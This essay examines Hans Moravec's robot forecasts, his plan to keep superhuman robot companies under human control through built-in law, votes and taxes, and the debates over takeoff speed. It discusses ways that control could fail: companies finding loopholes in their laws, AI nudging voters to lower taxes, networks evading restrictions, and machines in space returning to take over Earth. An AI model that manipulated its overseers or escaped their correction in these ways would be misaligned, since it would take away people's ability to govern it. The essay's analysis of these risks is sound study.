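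Moravec expected that in 2025 factory computers with 100 million MIPS would use theorem-proving software to turn complex goals into detailed robot programs. The idea came from Shakey, a robot built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s. Its reasoning program described the world in logical sentences and looked for a sequence of actions that would provably lead to the desired result. On a computer with 0.1 MIPS, it could handle only a few blocks. Moravec expected fourth-generation robots to do this kind of planning in realistic surroundings without the factory's help.

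At each step, then, robots get about a third of the power that the factory computers had, if the fourth generation has 30 million MIPS. But Moravec doesn't describe any factory computers supporting the fourth generation. Human engineers have designed every robot up to this point, and the robots take over that job next.

Testing slows this process, especially at the start. Moravec knew from failed products that customers would reject a robot that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, but would accept one that ran for six months without trouble. Engineers had reached that standard only on prearranged routes, by fixing the most common failures and then the rarer ones this exposed. A company with a hundred robots could collect six months' worth of operation in two days, but it would still have to wait for slow problems such as worn parts.

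In the second generation, the conditioning modules would interact in ways too complicated to predict. Moravec considered trials in real robots "the acid test", but too slow and dangerous for sorting through many rough candidates, so he wanted to screen them in simulation first. That simulation would need thousands of models learned from working robots, of things like how likely a certain grip is to lift a certain object, and people would have to supervise the data collection. Building the third generation's simulators would take thousands of programmers as well as robots gathering experience.

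Once the simulators exist, much of the trial and error can run as fast as computers allow. The fourth generation also uses them to check its reasoning, discarding any conclusion that fails in a simulated case. Each generation therefore relies less on physical trials to improve, which should make later improvements quicker. Improvement should also speed up because, as Platt points out, a robot that has mastered a skill can send it to other robots over a network, so millions of machines can divide up the work of learning about the world.

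Moravec expected sales to pay for this development. When he wrote in 1999, only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were at work worldwide, and their makers were struggling or had gone out of business. He planned to start with a basketball-sized navigation head that companies could attach to existing industrial vehicles. He counted 10,000 automatic transporters, 100,000 cleaning machines and possibly a million forklift trucks as candidates. He expected the income and experience to lead to robot vacuum cleaners for the home, costing $1,000 rather than $10,000, then to cleaning robots with arms, and then to the first universal robots. He expected second-generation robots to be used everywhere and perhaps become the largest industry on earth.

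Buyers would therefore influence how fast robots improved. Moravec told Platt that people would be free to choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and so on through the generations. If they refused at some stage, the money for the next one would run out. He thought they would accept each time, and strong sales would attract more investment and could shorten the stages.

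### Wages, dividends and pensions

Moravec expected robots to put people out of work long before they could do everything. The Industrial Revolution had done the same to millions of home workers, who then competed for too few factory jobs. After difficult political changes, working hours gradually fell by half, which spread the remaining work among more people. Moravec doubted that shorter hours would be enough this time, since the average working day would eventually have to shrink to almost nothing.

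Moravec thought people would move into services until nearly all of them worked to amuse one another, while robots grew the food and made the goods. But a service economy depends on people in farming and manufacturing spending their wages on services, which gives service workers the money to buy food and goods. Robots don't buy services, so as the last human workers leave those industries, money collects there and stops returning to service workers. In the extreme case, which Moravec called ridiculous, robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

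Shareholders would prevent that extreme, because they collect dividends however few people a company employs. Everyone else would have to earn a living by serving them, much as craftsmen once served the nobility. Moravec didn't think voters would accept this, and discussed two ways of sharing the income. James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested in the early 1980s that every citizen receive stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec also proposed using taxes on robot companies to expand American social security and gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth". He described the result as "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

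The pension scheme shows why the pace matters. Moravec gave no timetable, but lowering the retirement age from 65 to zero between 2000 and 2040 would mean cutting it by about twenty months a year. A legislature could do that in steps and correct mistakes as it went. If robots replaced the same workers in two years, the retirement age would have to fall by more than thirty years a year, and the government would need a way to tax the new companies almost immediately.

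Moravec forecast that the first companies to run entirely without people would appear around 2050. According to Platt, a company could automate itself from the bottom up, starting with the assembly line, then bookkeeping, product design, planning and finally management. Moravec expected taxes to be such a company's largest expense and human customers its main source of income. Ordinary goods would be too cheap to earn much profit, so companies would have to keep inventing new products, using automated research that grew better and faster. People would keep the right to vote, and therefore the power to set taxes and the laws that bind the companies.

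Their power to tax would be limited, because robot companies don't need a trained local workforce and could move to wherever taxes are lower. Moravec expected communities that taxed too heavily to lose their companies and learn to ask for less. He did not estimate how large a pension this competition would allow.

By 1999 Moravec was predicting companies with neither human employees nor human investors. Albus's trusts could not own shares in such companies, so people would receive income from the companies only through taxes. Their livelihood would depend almost entirely on keeping political control over businesses far more capable than they were.

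Moravec cited the oil states of the Persian Gulf as societies that had already made a similar change. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates spread their new wealth among their citizens within a single generation, while foreign workers did much of the labour. He wrote that most citizens seemed content. He thought that life as hunter-gatherers had prepared people well for leisure, since in good conditions our ancestors could collect several days' food in an afternoon. A sudden takeoff would give societies much less than a generation to adjust.

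### How fast after human level?

The decade-long stages end in 2040 with the fourth generation, which has "the general competence of human beings" and then designs its own successors. Moravec described no fifth generation and never said the next step would also take a decade. If the earlier stages lasted ten years because of human engineering and the falling price of computers, there is little reason to expect the same pace once robots do the engineering.

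Moravec's writing suggests that he expected progress to speed up. In *Mind Children*, he predicted that machines would carry on "their own construction and increasingly rapid self-improvement, without us". In his 1993 essay, intelligent machines conduct their affairs "on an ever faster, ever smaller scale" once the slow pace of human learning no longer limits them.

His fourth-generation robots would also be well past human level in some respects from the start. Moravec expected reasoning programs, which already matched people in some areas, to be "quite superhuman" by the time perception and movement caught up. A robot could then be as good as a person at finding a knife and far better at planning how to use it. In 1999 he was sure that fourth-generation robots, once properly educated, would outperform people at everything, intellectual or physical. On that account, the fourth generation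 would need only further education to become superintelligent.

Space would allow the fastest growth. Moravec told Platt that robot companies would move some of their operations off Earth, and that a research division whose parent company went bankrupt could become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Competition among such machines would lead to what Platt called runaway evolution. When the machines eventually turned to Earth, Moravec expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". In his 1993 essay, he allowed for some delays even in space. Superintelligent machines would still make serious mistakes, because prototypes reveal only short-term problems.

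In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) also explored mathematically when growth in computing would reach a singularity, in the sense of a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician, had used the term for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, *W*, multiplies the speed of computers, *V*, so that *V* = e^*W*. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, computing grows exponentially, as it had for decades. If computers also add knowledge in proportion to their speed, the equations become:

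d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*, which gives *V* = 1/(e^(−*t*) − 1)

The 1 stands for the human contribution and *V* for that of the computers. Growth looks exponential at first, then becomes faster than exponential and reaches infinity at *t* = 0. Moravec did not convert this into years, but the conversion is simple. Computers contribute as much as people when *V* = 1, at *t* = −ln 2. Under human research alone, computing power doubles every ln 2 units of time. The singularity therefore comes exactly one doubling time after computers match the whole human research effort, or twelve months if the doubling time is one year.

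Moravec then called his first assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of multiplying its effect. In a weaker version, the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so that *V* = *W*². The solution is *W* = tan *t*. Computers match the human contribution at *t* = π/4, and the singularity arrives at *t* = π/2. The two stages are equally long, so if computers took eighty years to match the human contribution, the singularity would arrive eighty years later.

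Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) let a quantity *x*, starting at 1, grow at a rate equal to *x* raised to some power. Any power above 1 produces a singularity, which comes at *t* = 1 if the power is 2, *t* = 10 if it is 1.1, and *t* = 100 if it is 1.01. Moravec did not say which power describes the real world, so these equations are not a forecast. They do show that he took runaway growth seriously and knew that small changes in the assumptions could delay it a great deal.

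### The preference LessWrong attributes to him

LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* gives no source for its claim that Moravec thought a soft takeoff would be preferable, safer and easier to engineer. An older version of the entry, LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, attributes the same view to Vinge, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. It has no footnote either, and it links to Moravec's book *Robot* without citing a passage. The revisions in Alignment Forum's *AI Takeoff*, on a sister site for alignment research, show that Kurzweil's name was later removed but the rest of the sentence stayed.

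No such statement appears in Moravec's essays of 1993, 1994 and 1999, his notes on the singularity, his interview with Platt, or Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave in April 2026. *Robot* may contain one, but without a page reference the claim remains unsupported.

The idea that Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil all preferred a soft takeoff may have started with Vinge. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) defined a soft takeoff as one that takes years and a hard takeoff as one that might take less than 100 hours. He listed Moravec's *Robot* and a book by Kurzweil as examples of the soft kind. He then wrote that there were many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff, referring readers to the same two authors, and that it was very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one. A careless reader could easily have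 thought that all three men had expressed Vinge's preference. The older LessWrong entry links to both books and to a talk by Vinge on avoiding a hard takeoff, which makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

Some of Moravec's remarks come close to the view attributed to him. In 1993 he called freely compounding superintelligence "too dangerous for Earth" and wanted to confine it to space, where he was content to let it grow as fast as it could. In 1998 he preferred patient work to a crash programme, but that choice concerned how soon human-level AI would arrive. He also doubted that people like him could do much about the pace of progress, and told Platt they were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder".

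## How Moravec hoped to keep control, and what he says now

In his 1993 essay, Moravec proposed a plan for keeping superhuman companies under human control, based on how the law treats ordinary corporations. The law treats a corporation as a person in some respects, such as letting it own property and make contracts, but gives it no right to life. Competitors can drive it out of business and courts can dissolve it. Moravec argued that fines, restrictions and dissolution would still work on a company with no people in it, because a company survives only while its assets earn enough to cover its expenses.

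### Votes, taxes and built-in law

Only people would vote. Moravec saw no precedent or motive for giving robots the vote, which he counted among the very few advantages people would still have. He expected "few qualms" about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage". Enslaving a person takes force and constant vigilance because people inherit needs of their own, but engineers could build a robot that enjoys its role. He pointed out that evolution had already produced the worker castes of social insects.

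Voters would mostly use their power to protect the pensions that robot companies pay for through taxes. Moravec also expected taxes to make the Earth safer, because high rates on large, dangerous facilities would push companies to do their riskiest research in space.

He also wanted to change companies' software in advance so that they would obey the law. He assumed that a corporate mind would be organised like his fourth-generation robots. Powerful reasoning and simulation modules would work out what the company could do and what would follow. Much simpler conditioning modules would then rate those outcomes as good or bad, and the ratings would determine the company's character. Lawmakers would therefore need to control only the ratings. Moravec compared this to the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, but he thought the built-in rules might include all of corporate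 law, with weightings to settle conflicts between them.

Building laws into a company's motives would change how it decides whether to break them. Suppose a company could gain $20 million by breaking a law, with a one-in-ten chance of a $100 million fine. The expected fine is $10 million, so a company that cares only about money breaks the law. A company that is also motivated to obey the law counts the offence against the plan even if nobody would ever find out, and rejects the plan if it gives that motive enough weight. Moravec thought companies with properly adjusted laws would be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

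Moravec didn't expect the first version of the rules to work perfectly. Companies wouldn't want to cheat, but they might find "creative interpretations" of the laws, so people would need to tune the rules for a time to make companies follow their intended spirit. In a hypothetical case, a company with a strong built-in duty to protect its customers' health might refuse to sell them anything fattening. Lawmakers would then adjust the weighting of that duty and see what happened. Moravec did not say how long this period would last.

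Accidents, unforeseen interactions or human malice could still produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals. Moravec proposed "police" clauses that would make lawful companies act together against it, by refusing it services or using force. Anti-trust clauses would limit collusion and make any company that grew too large split into competitors. The police clauses depend on the anti-trust clauses, because lawful companies can suppress a rogue only if they are stronger than it. Other clauses would limit the powers companies could sell to people who wanted to cause trouble.

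When Moravec described these clauses, Platt objected that they were a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people created it, and he expected the best minds of the twenty-first century to work on the laws and how to implement them.

### Runaway growth in space

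Corporate law would not bind individual people, and Moravec had already speculated in *Mind Children* about replacing every part of a person's body and brain with something better. Someone who did this could become as dangerous as a rogue company. He thought that if governments banned it, some people would do it secretly, with "very ugly confrontations" when others found out. Without restrictions, though, transformed humans might trample the planet, deliberately or by accident.

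As a compromise, people on Earth could improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up their legal standing as a human, and with it their police protection, pension, vote and right to live on Earth. In return, they would get enough money for a comfortable home in space, and complete freedom there. Moravec suggested that voters might also let them leave behind a copy of themselves that had been psychologically modified to prefer staying.

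Moravec thought freely compounding superintelligence was too dangerous for Earth, and the same principle explains why he wanted to keep it in space. His gradual path therefore includes runaway growth and relies on keeping it away from people.

But Moravec's own account gives reasons to doubt that this separation would last. A research division left in space after its parent company failed would rarely meet a situation that its built-in laws covered, and it would keep altering itself without any direction from voters. Moravec suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence, but he also expected space to develop faster than what he called "Earth's tame economy". If machine capacity doubled every year in space and every two years on Earth, it would grow about a millionfold in space over twenty years but only about a thousandfold on Earth, so the defenders would fall further behind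 every year. According to Improve the News' *Hans Moravec*, he said in October 1995 that he did not think humanity would last long under such conditions.

Moravec had reasons to hope that the machines in space would behave decently. He imagined that each would have a constitution of basic principles that it rarely altered, and that former companies would probably keep much of corporate law in theirs. The machines would also live indefinitely and remember billions of others, so cheats would struggle to find partners. This gives the machines a good reason to be honest with one another, but it protects people much less, because people would have little to offer as partners. It would protect them more if the machines also judged one another by how they treated humans. Moravec also expected constitutions to evolve by natural selection. A machine whose constitution made it spend resources on protecting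 people could be at a disadvantage against machines without such a principle.

### Who corrects the laws

The plan assumes that engineers can write motives directly into a machine, that mistakes show up early enough to correct, and that companies cannot steer the voters who are supposed to correct them.

Motives may be harder to write in than Moravec's design suggests. The ratings come from separate, simple modules, but he expected even the conditioning modules of second-generation household robots to interact in ways nobody could predict. Corporate law is much harder to put into a simple module, because it uses words such as "reasonable" and "fair", which courts interpret case by case. If the conditioning modules cannot interpret these words, the company's reasoning modules will have to, and the most capable part of the company will then decide what its own laws mean.

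Tuning works best on mistakes that people can see. Customers would soon complain about a company that refused to sell them cake, but they might take years to notice one that was slowly making them dependent on it. Moravec admitted that the robots would be "a moving target", since their automated research would keep producing better robot researchers. He expected the instruments of control to grow in power too. But if a legislature takes a year to amend a rule and a company redesigns itself every month, the company will have changed twelve times by the time the rule is amended. Slower progress would help with that delay, but it would not reveal a fault that the company's human overseers cannot recognise.

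Moravec's own essay undermines the assumption about voters. He expected companies to compete for customers by building ever more detailed models of human psychology. The superintelligences, "just doing their job", would then "manipulate them with subtle cues and nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers". He presented this as a side effect of good salesmanship and did not connect it with elections, but the customers are also the voters. A company that can nudge people towards its products could also nudge them to vote for lower taxes, and it would have a strong motive to do so because taxes would be its biggest expense.

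Moravec could have answered that the built-in laws would forbid political manipulation and that lawful companies wouldn't want to break them, but the plan relies on the same voters to write that law and notice when it fails. Competition between companies wouldn't solve the problem either. Rival firms might push customers towards different products, but they would all benefit from lower taxes and looser rules. The companies' influence over voters seems to be the most serious flaw in the plan, because voters under that influence may no longer want to correct anything.

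The plan also depends on communities insisting on similar rules. Moravec expected large countries to become less important and people to live in small "tribes", each with its own customs and taxes. Tribes would compete for companies, which would hold down taxes but could also weaken safety rules. A tribe that required years of tuning might lose its companies to one that required a month. Moravec mentions votes on "pan-tribal matters", so he had some common authority in mind, but he did not explain how it would enforce a minimum standard.

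### Machine descendants and Weizenbaum's objection

These safeguards were supposed to give people a long and comfortable retirement, but Moravec did not want humans to rule forever. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 1987 text in which he expected machines to become something "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". In *Mind Children*, he described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but insisted this was not oblivion. According to Huxiu, he said in 1999 that the noblest role he could imagine for humanity was to produce artificial offspring who surpass us as far as possible.

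One of his reasons was that people are badly suited to the world they have made. In a passage from the Platt interview that Elon University reproduces, he said that evolution had adapted us to live in villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, but that we now live in cities of millions and support ourselves with unnatural tasks, like animals trained to do circus tricks. He said we could change ourselves and could also build children better suited to the new conditions.

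Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was one of Moravec's harshest critics. According to *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, which publishes a 1998 interview with him, Weizenbaum was born to Jewish parents in 1923 and fled Nazi Germany in 1936. Platt reports that Weizenbaum complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Moravec recalled in 2026 that they had once debated in Germany before an audience clearly on Weizenbaum's side. As Huxiu retells it, Weizenbaum argued that Moravec was in effect talking about the genocide of biological humans. Moravec remembered thinking that no species lasts forever.

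That thought does not answer the objection. Everyone dies eventually, but that doesn't make killing acceptable, and Weizenbaum's charge was about what people would deliberately bring about. Moravec gives a better defence in his 1993 essay, where people keep their income, their vote and their legal protection, and nobody has to leave Earth or give up their body. If humanity dwindled under those conditions through people's free choices, "genocide" would be the wrong word.

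But this defence depends on the safeguards working, and Moravec did not claim they would hold indefinitely. Huxiu says he accepted the possibility of an Oedipal ending, in which robots evolve in space and come back to destroy what remains of their biological ancestors. He did not look forward to this, but it doesn't seem to have troubled him much. Anyone who built the machines expecting that ending would find Weizenbaum's charge much harder to dismiss.

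Wright argues that ideas like Moravec's gave many powerful people in the technology industry a reason to build machines more capable than humans, whatever the risk. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) begins with one guest's memory of a Silicon Valley dinner party, where the host told a group of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. If the people who build the machines welcome being replaced, they have less reason to maintain safeguards meant to keep humans in control.

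### The 2026 interview

Moravec withdrew from public life a few years after *Robot* appeared in 1999. In April 2026 he agreed to the interview with *New York* magazine that Huxiu retells. He was 77 and living with his wife Ella in a retirement community in central Pennsylvania. He said he had grown tired of travelling to persuade people and had wanted to build the future instead of predicting it. He did so through Seegrid, his industrial robot company. In 2022 doctors diagnosed him with myasthenia gravis, a disease that severely weakens the muscles, and he now spends most of the day in a reclining chair. He regards himself as a spectator and is delighted that AI keeps progressing without any effort from him.

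Moravec spends much of his time talking to ChatGPT about nuclear energy, starship designs and the future of AI. He has owned several robot vacuum cleaners, and says his latest is the first to do what he expected in the 1980s that such machines would do. He had predicted that successive generations of robots would develop perception and movement before reasoning, but his chatbot can already discuss technical subjects, while his household robot has only just become good at cleaning floors.

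The accounts of the interview differ on whether AI is ahead of Moravec's schedule. According to Huxiu, he said that progress was roughly on track and that the rest would not take long. Handley (2026) reports in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial*, a shorter account in Spanish, that he said progress was even faster than expected. Huxiu's version is probably more reliable, since it gives his answer in context, while Handley sums it up in a sentence. Both accounts compare progress with the graph in *Mind Children*, which shows computers matching the brain's computing power after about forty years, or around 2028. His later forecast of fourth-generation robots by 2040 is a separate prediction, and AI could meet one of these dates but miss the other.

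Moravec admitted that he had been wrong about how advanced AI would work. He had expected programs made of purpose-built modules with particular abilities, which would permit some kinds of behaviour and forbid others. ChatGPT instead runs on a neural network, a large set of connections that adjust as the system trains on data, so its developers do not write its abilities one by one. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the modern form of these networks, worked on the same corridor as Moravec at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec did not take the approach seriously.

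Moravec told the interviewer that neural networks had seemed to him to imitate a structure nobody understood, much as cargo cults built bamboo control towers and aeroplanes in the hope of getting the cargo that real ones brought. He was therefore astonished that Hinton's ideas led so quickly to machines that could pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Huxiu points out that other researchers had once dismissed Moravec's own ideas with much the same argument. He had told them that enough computing power could make up for a lack of theory, and neural networks were a better example of this than he had expected.

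His mistake about neural networks also affects his plan for control. Moravec had assumed that people would decide every detail of the machines' motives and code those motives into the modules. A neural network's behaviour comes more from training than from code that developers write, so there may be no separate module in which to put the law. Developers can still train a network to obey rules, but they then have to observe its behaviour, or do the difficult work of studying its internal connections, to find out what it has learned. Moravec now doubts that built-in restrictions will work very well, because he has seen how neural networks get around them. This is a retired roboticist's impression, and he offered no measurements, but it counts against his own plan.

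*30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list the pseudonymous writer Gwern prepared for the interview, asks whether internalised law for robot companies still looks like a plausible way to align AI. Moravec's doubts about restrictions suggest he would now say no. Votes, taxes and fines do not themselves require built-in motives. But Moravec was counting on lawful companies to deal with any rogue too powerful for people to punish, and without built-in law there is less reason to expect those companies to help.

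Moravec seems calm about this. According to Huxiu, he said people will have to make way for the machines in any case. He doesn't expect to see the world that follows, and he no longer wants to upload his own mind, which he thinks sounds uncomfortable and rather painful.

His doubts also make it less certain that unlimited self-redesign would stay in space. In the 1993 plan, built-in law was one of the main things stopping companies on Earth from redesigning themselves without limit. If that law fails, superintelligence could start compounding freely on Earth as soon as machines can do their own research, decades before 2100, the date Moravec had in mind.

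## The argument for a sudden intelligence explosion and the replies to it

I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, and both men thought that intelligent machines would soon outdo their makers. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing's 1951 forecast that thinking machines would need little time "to outstrip our feeble powers", and finds an early version of the intelligence explosion in a 1959 text by Good. The famous version is Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reproduces Good's own note on the paper, it grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Good didn't intend the paper as a warning, and its abstract begins by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

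The argument takes up a single paragraph and has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, as Good defines it, far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993) includes this condition when he quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

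Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explained why the fourth step follows. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can build one better than the best that people can build. Since people built the first machine, it can build one better than itself. Its successor is a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies to it.

This reasoning doesn't establish how much better each generation will be. The philosopher Chalmers argued that the explosion also requires what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or because returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a gain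 of only 5 per cent in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after. If the gains kept halving, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point. Every machine would still design a better one, as Good said, but there would be no explosion. According to a blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, this outcome is very plausible because computer chess already shows diminishing returns.

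Good's third step also has a weakness, because he compared the machine with any one person, and designing a computer takes many people. Bostrom noted in the late 1990s that a new chip took about 400 engineers, and that a modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion. A machine that outperforms each of those engineers may still fall short of all 400 working together. To match them, it would have to be far better than any one of them, or there would have to be many copies of it.

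Even if the proportionality thesis is true, the explosion need not be sudden. Suppose each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, as in Chalmers's example. Reaching it takes 49 generations, which is about half a century at one generation a year or eleven months at one a week. A sudden takeoff therefore requires each improvement to make the next one easy enough to keep the pace rising. Chalmers expected the pace to rise, because machines beyond human level would run on much faster hardware than brains. He thought superintelligence might well follow within years, though he argued only that it would follow within decades.

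Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985 and Yudkowsky in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and human-level machines do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so speed would reach its physical limit within that time. The machines could reach that limit without becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky later marked his 1996 article obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

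Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030 and then create still more intelligent beings "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this with the evolution of thought. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would make a comparable leap beyond people. He admitted he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the breakthrough.

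Vinge's analogy leaves out the work of building a simulator. Fast mental trials are useful only if they run on an accurate model of the world, and Moravec expected building one to be a large job even for his third-generation robots.

### Spare hardware, missing insights and fast minds

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats the speed of a takeoff as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. He expected the effort to grow after AI reached human level, first because success would attract investors and later because the AI would do more of the work itself. He also gave several reasons why the difficulty might be low. In *Superintelligence 6*, the researcher Katja Grace summarised his case and found it weak.

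Her evidence on investment comes from renewable energy. Government funding rose sharply around the early 1980s, after the 1979 oil crisis, but she found surprisingly little relationship between funding and technical progress. Some of the progress curves were almost straight lines. One example can't settle whether funding speeds up progress, and money may speed up AI more than it does solar panels, because AI companies can buy more computing power immediately.

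The best-known reason for low difficulty is a hardware overhang. If software is the hard part, computers keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the right program. Suppose $1,000 buys enough computing power to match a brain, but researchers find the program ten years later, after prices have halved every year. $1,000 of hardware can then run about a thousand copies of the first human-level program. Vinge thought something like this was likely because he expected many false starts in software, which would delay thinking machines until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

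In a 2010 talk, Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman concluded that an early intelligence explosion would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one, as Sandberg reported in *Why early singularities are softer*. If the AI program arrives early, it has little spare hardware to use.

Bostrom pointed to a similar surplus of written knowledge. A human-level machine that reads very fast could work through the whole internet and quickly become much more capable. A good reply to both ideas, from the discussion under Grace's summary, is that researchers would use these surpluses before reaching human level. They would have little reason to build a machine that can read that fast and not have it read most of the internet along the way. If hardware is cheap and can make up for poor software, they will also have bought a lot of it before their software is good. Large language models support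 the point about reading, because they learned from enormous collections of text while still far below human level at most tasks.

This reply works less well for a small or secretive project, which might reach human level on a few machines and only then get access to many more. A human-level AI could also gain resources its builders never had, by earning money or stealing computing time. Grace noted that an overhang can be used up only once, but a single jump could be enough if the overhang is large.

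Bostrom's next reason was that researchers might have everything except one last insight. Progress would seem hard until someone had the idea, and then a program that barely worked would become very capable. John McCarthy similarly thought that existing computers might already be powerful enough. If he was right, there had been a hardware overhang since the 1970s. Moravec, whose adviser was McCarthy, recalled in 2004 that McCarthy had joked that AI still needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Grace replied that a single last insight is conceivable but seems rare in large projects, and that one could make the same argument about any technology. McCarthy's joke also implies five breakthroughs, so AI would improve in five steps unless the ideas are useless separately.

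Yudkowsky put more weight on how machines could think. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he examined what an AI could gain from a larger brain, faster processing, more copies or better methods of thought. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his example of minds running a million times as fast as ours. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and fit the centuries between Socrates and Turing into less than a day. Yudkowsky asked whether such minds would still take eighteen months to double the power of a chip. If doubling it required only thinking, they would need about 47 seconds.

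But chip design also takes experiments and factories, and the writer Kevin Kelly has objected that slow processes like these would soon hold up a faster mind. Vinge questioned how much speed alone could achieve. He called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman" and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. The example is less damaging than it looks, because a human-level machine could do research, which a dog can't do at any speed, and a faster machine would get through more of it.

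Copying researchers may also bring diminishing returns. When Yudkowsky sketched how an intelligence explosion might fizzle, he imagined a world in which millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only a little more than one would, because the easy discoveries have already been made. He doesn't expect that world, but it shows that a thousand copies of a researcher would not necessarily do a thousand times as much useful research.

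People may also misjudge how close a machine is to surpassing them. The gap between an ordinary person and a genius may be small on a scale that runs from mice to superintelligence, even though it looks enormous to us. Suppose a mouse scores 10, an ordinary person 100 and a genius 105, and machines gain five points a year. Machines would take eighteen years to get from mouse to ordinary person and one more year to reach genius. Bostrom warned that observers who see every machine below human level as simply stupid would miss most of those eighteen years of progress.

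Grace answered that this explains why people might mistake easy progress for hard progress, but gives no reason to think that progress is easy. How wide the human range looks also depends on the scale, and nobody has a common scale for the intelligence of mice, people and machines. The range turned out to be wide in chess, where programs were beating amateurs in the late 1960s but did not beat the world champion until 1997.

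### One mind or many firms

In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long debate about takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to develop tools that help improve one another. It would keep its best tools to itself until they were good enough for it to suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

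The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to improve the tools people think with. His team built early versions of hypertext, networked computing and the graphical interface, and in 1968 it showed the mouse, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart understood the computer, the most powerful invention of the century, years before almost anyone else, and his team's tools were supposed to help it build better ones. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

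Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have saved the project. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community that builds and uses the tools. A small team that keeps its tools secret cuts itself off from that community. He asked why anyone should expect a small group of AI minds to succeed where UberTool would fail.

A calculation in Grace's discussion of Bostrom helps explain Engelbart's failure. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend half a per cent of their working time searching. The change saves them 0.05 per cent of their time, so it barely speeds up their work on the next improvement. For the feedback to become strong, a company's products would have to do most of the company's work.

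Yudkowsky thought that an AI would meet that condition but that Engelbart's team had not. In his comments he called the important factor recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Better software helped Engelbart's engineers, but they still had the same brains. In his 2013 paper Yudkowsky extended the point to all of history. People invented farming, science and computers but could never use these advances to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve their basic methods of thinking, all of which an AI could do.

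*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a stronger claim by Yudkowsky from the 2008 posts. He argued that once a system improves the process that improves it, its growth should either die out or become explosive. Progress would be steady only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, a condition he called the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought AI was unlikely to meet.

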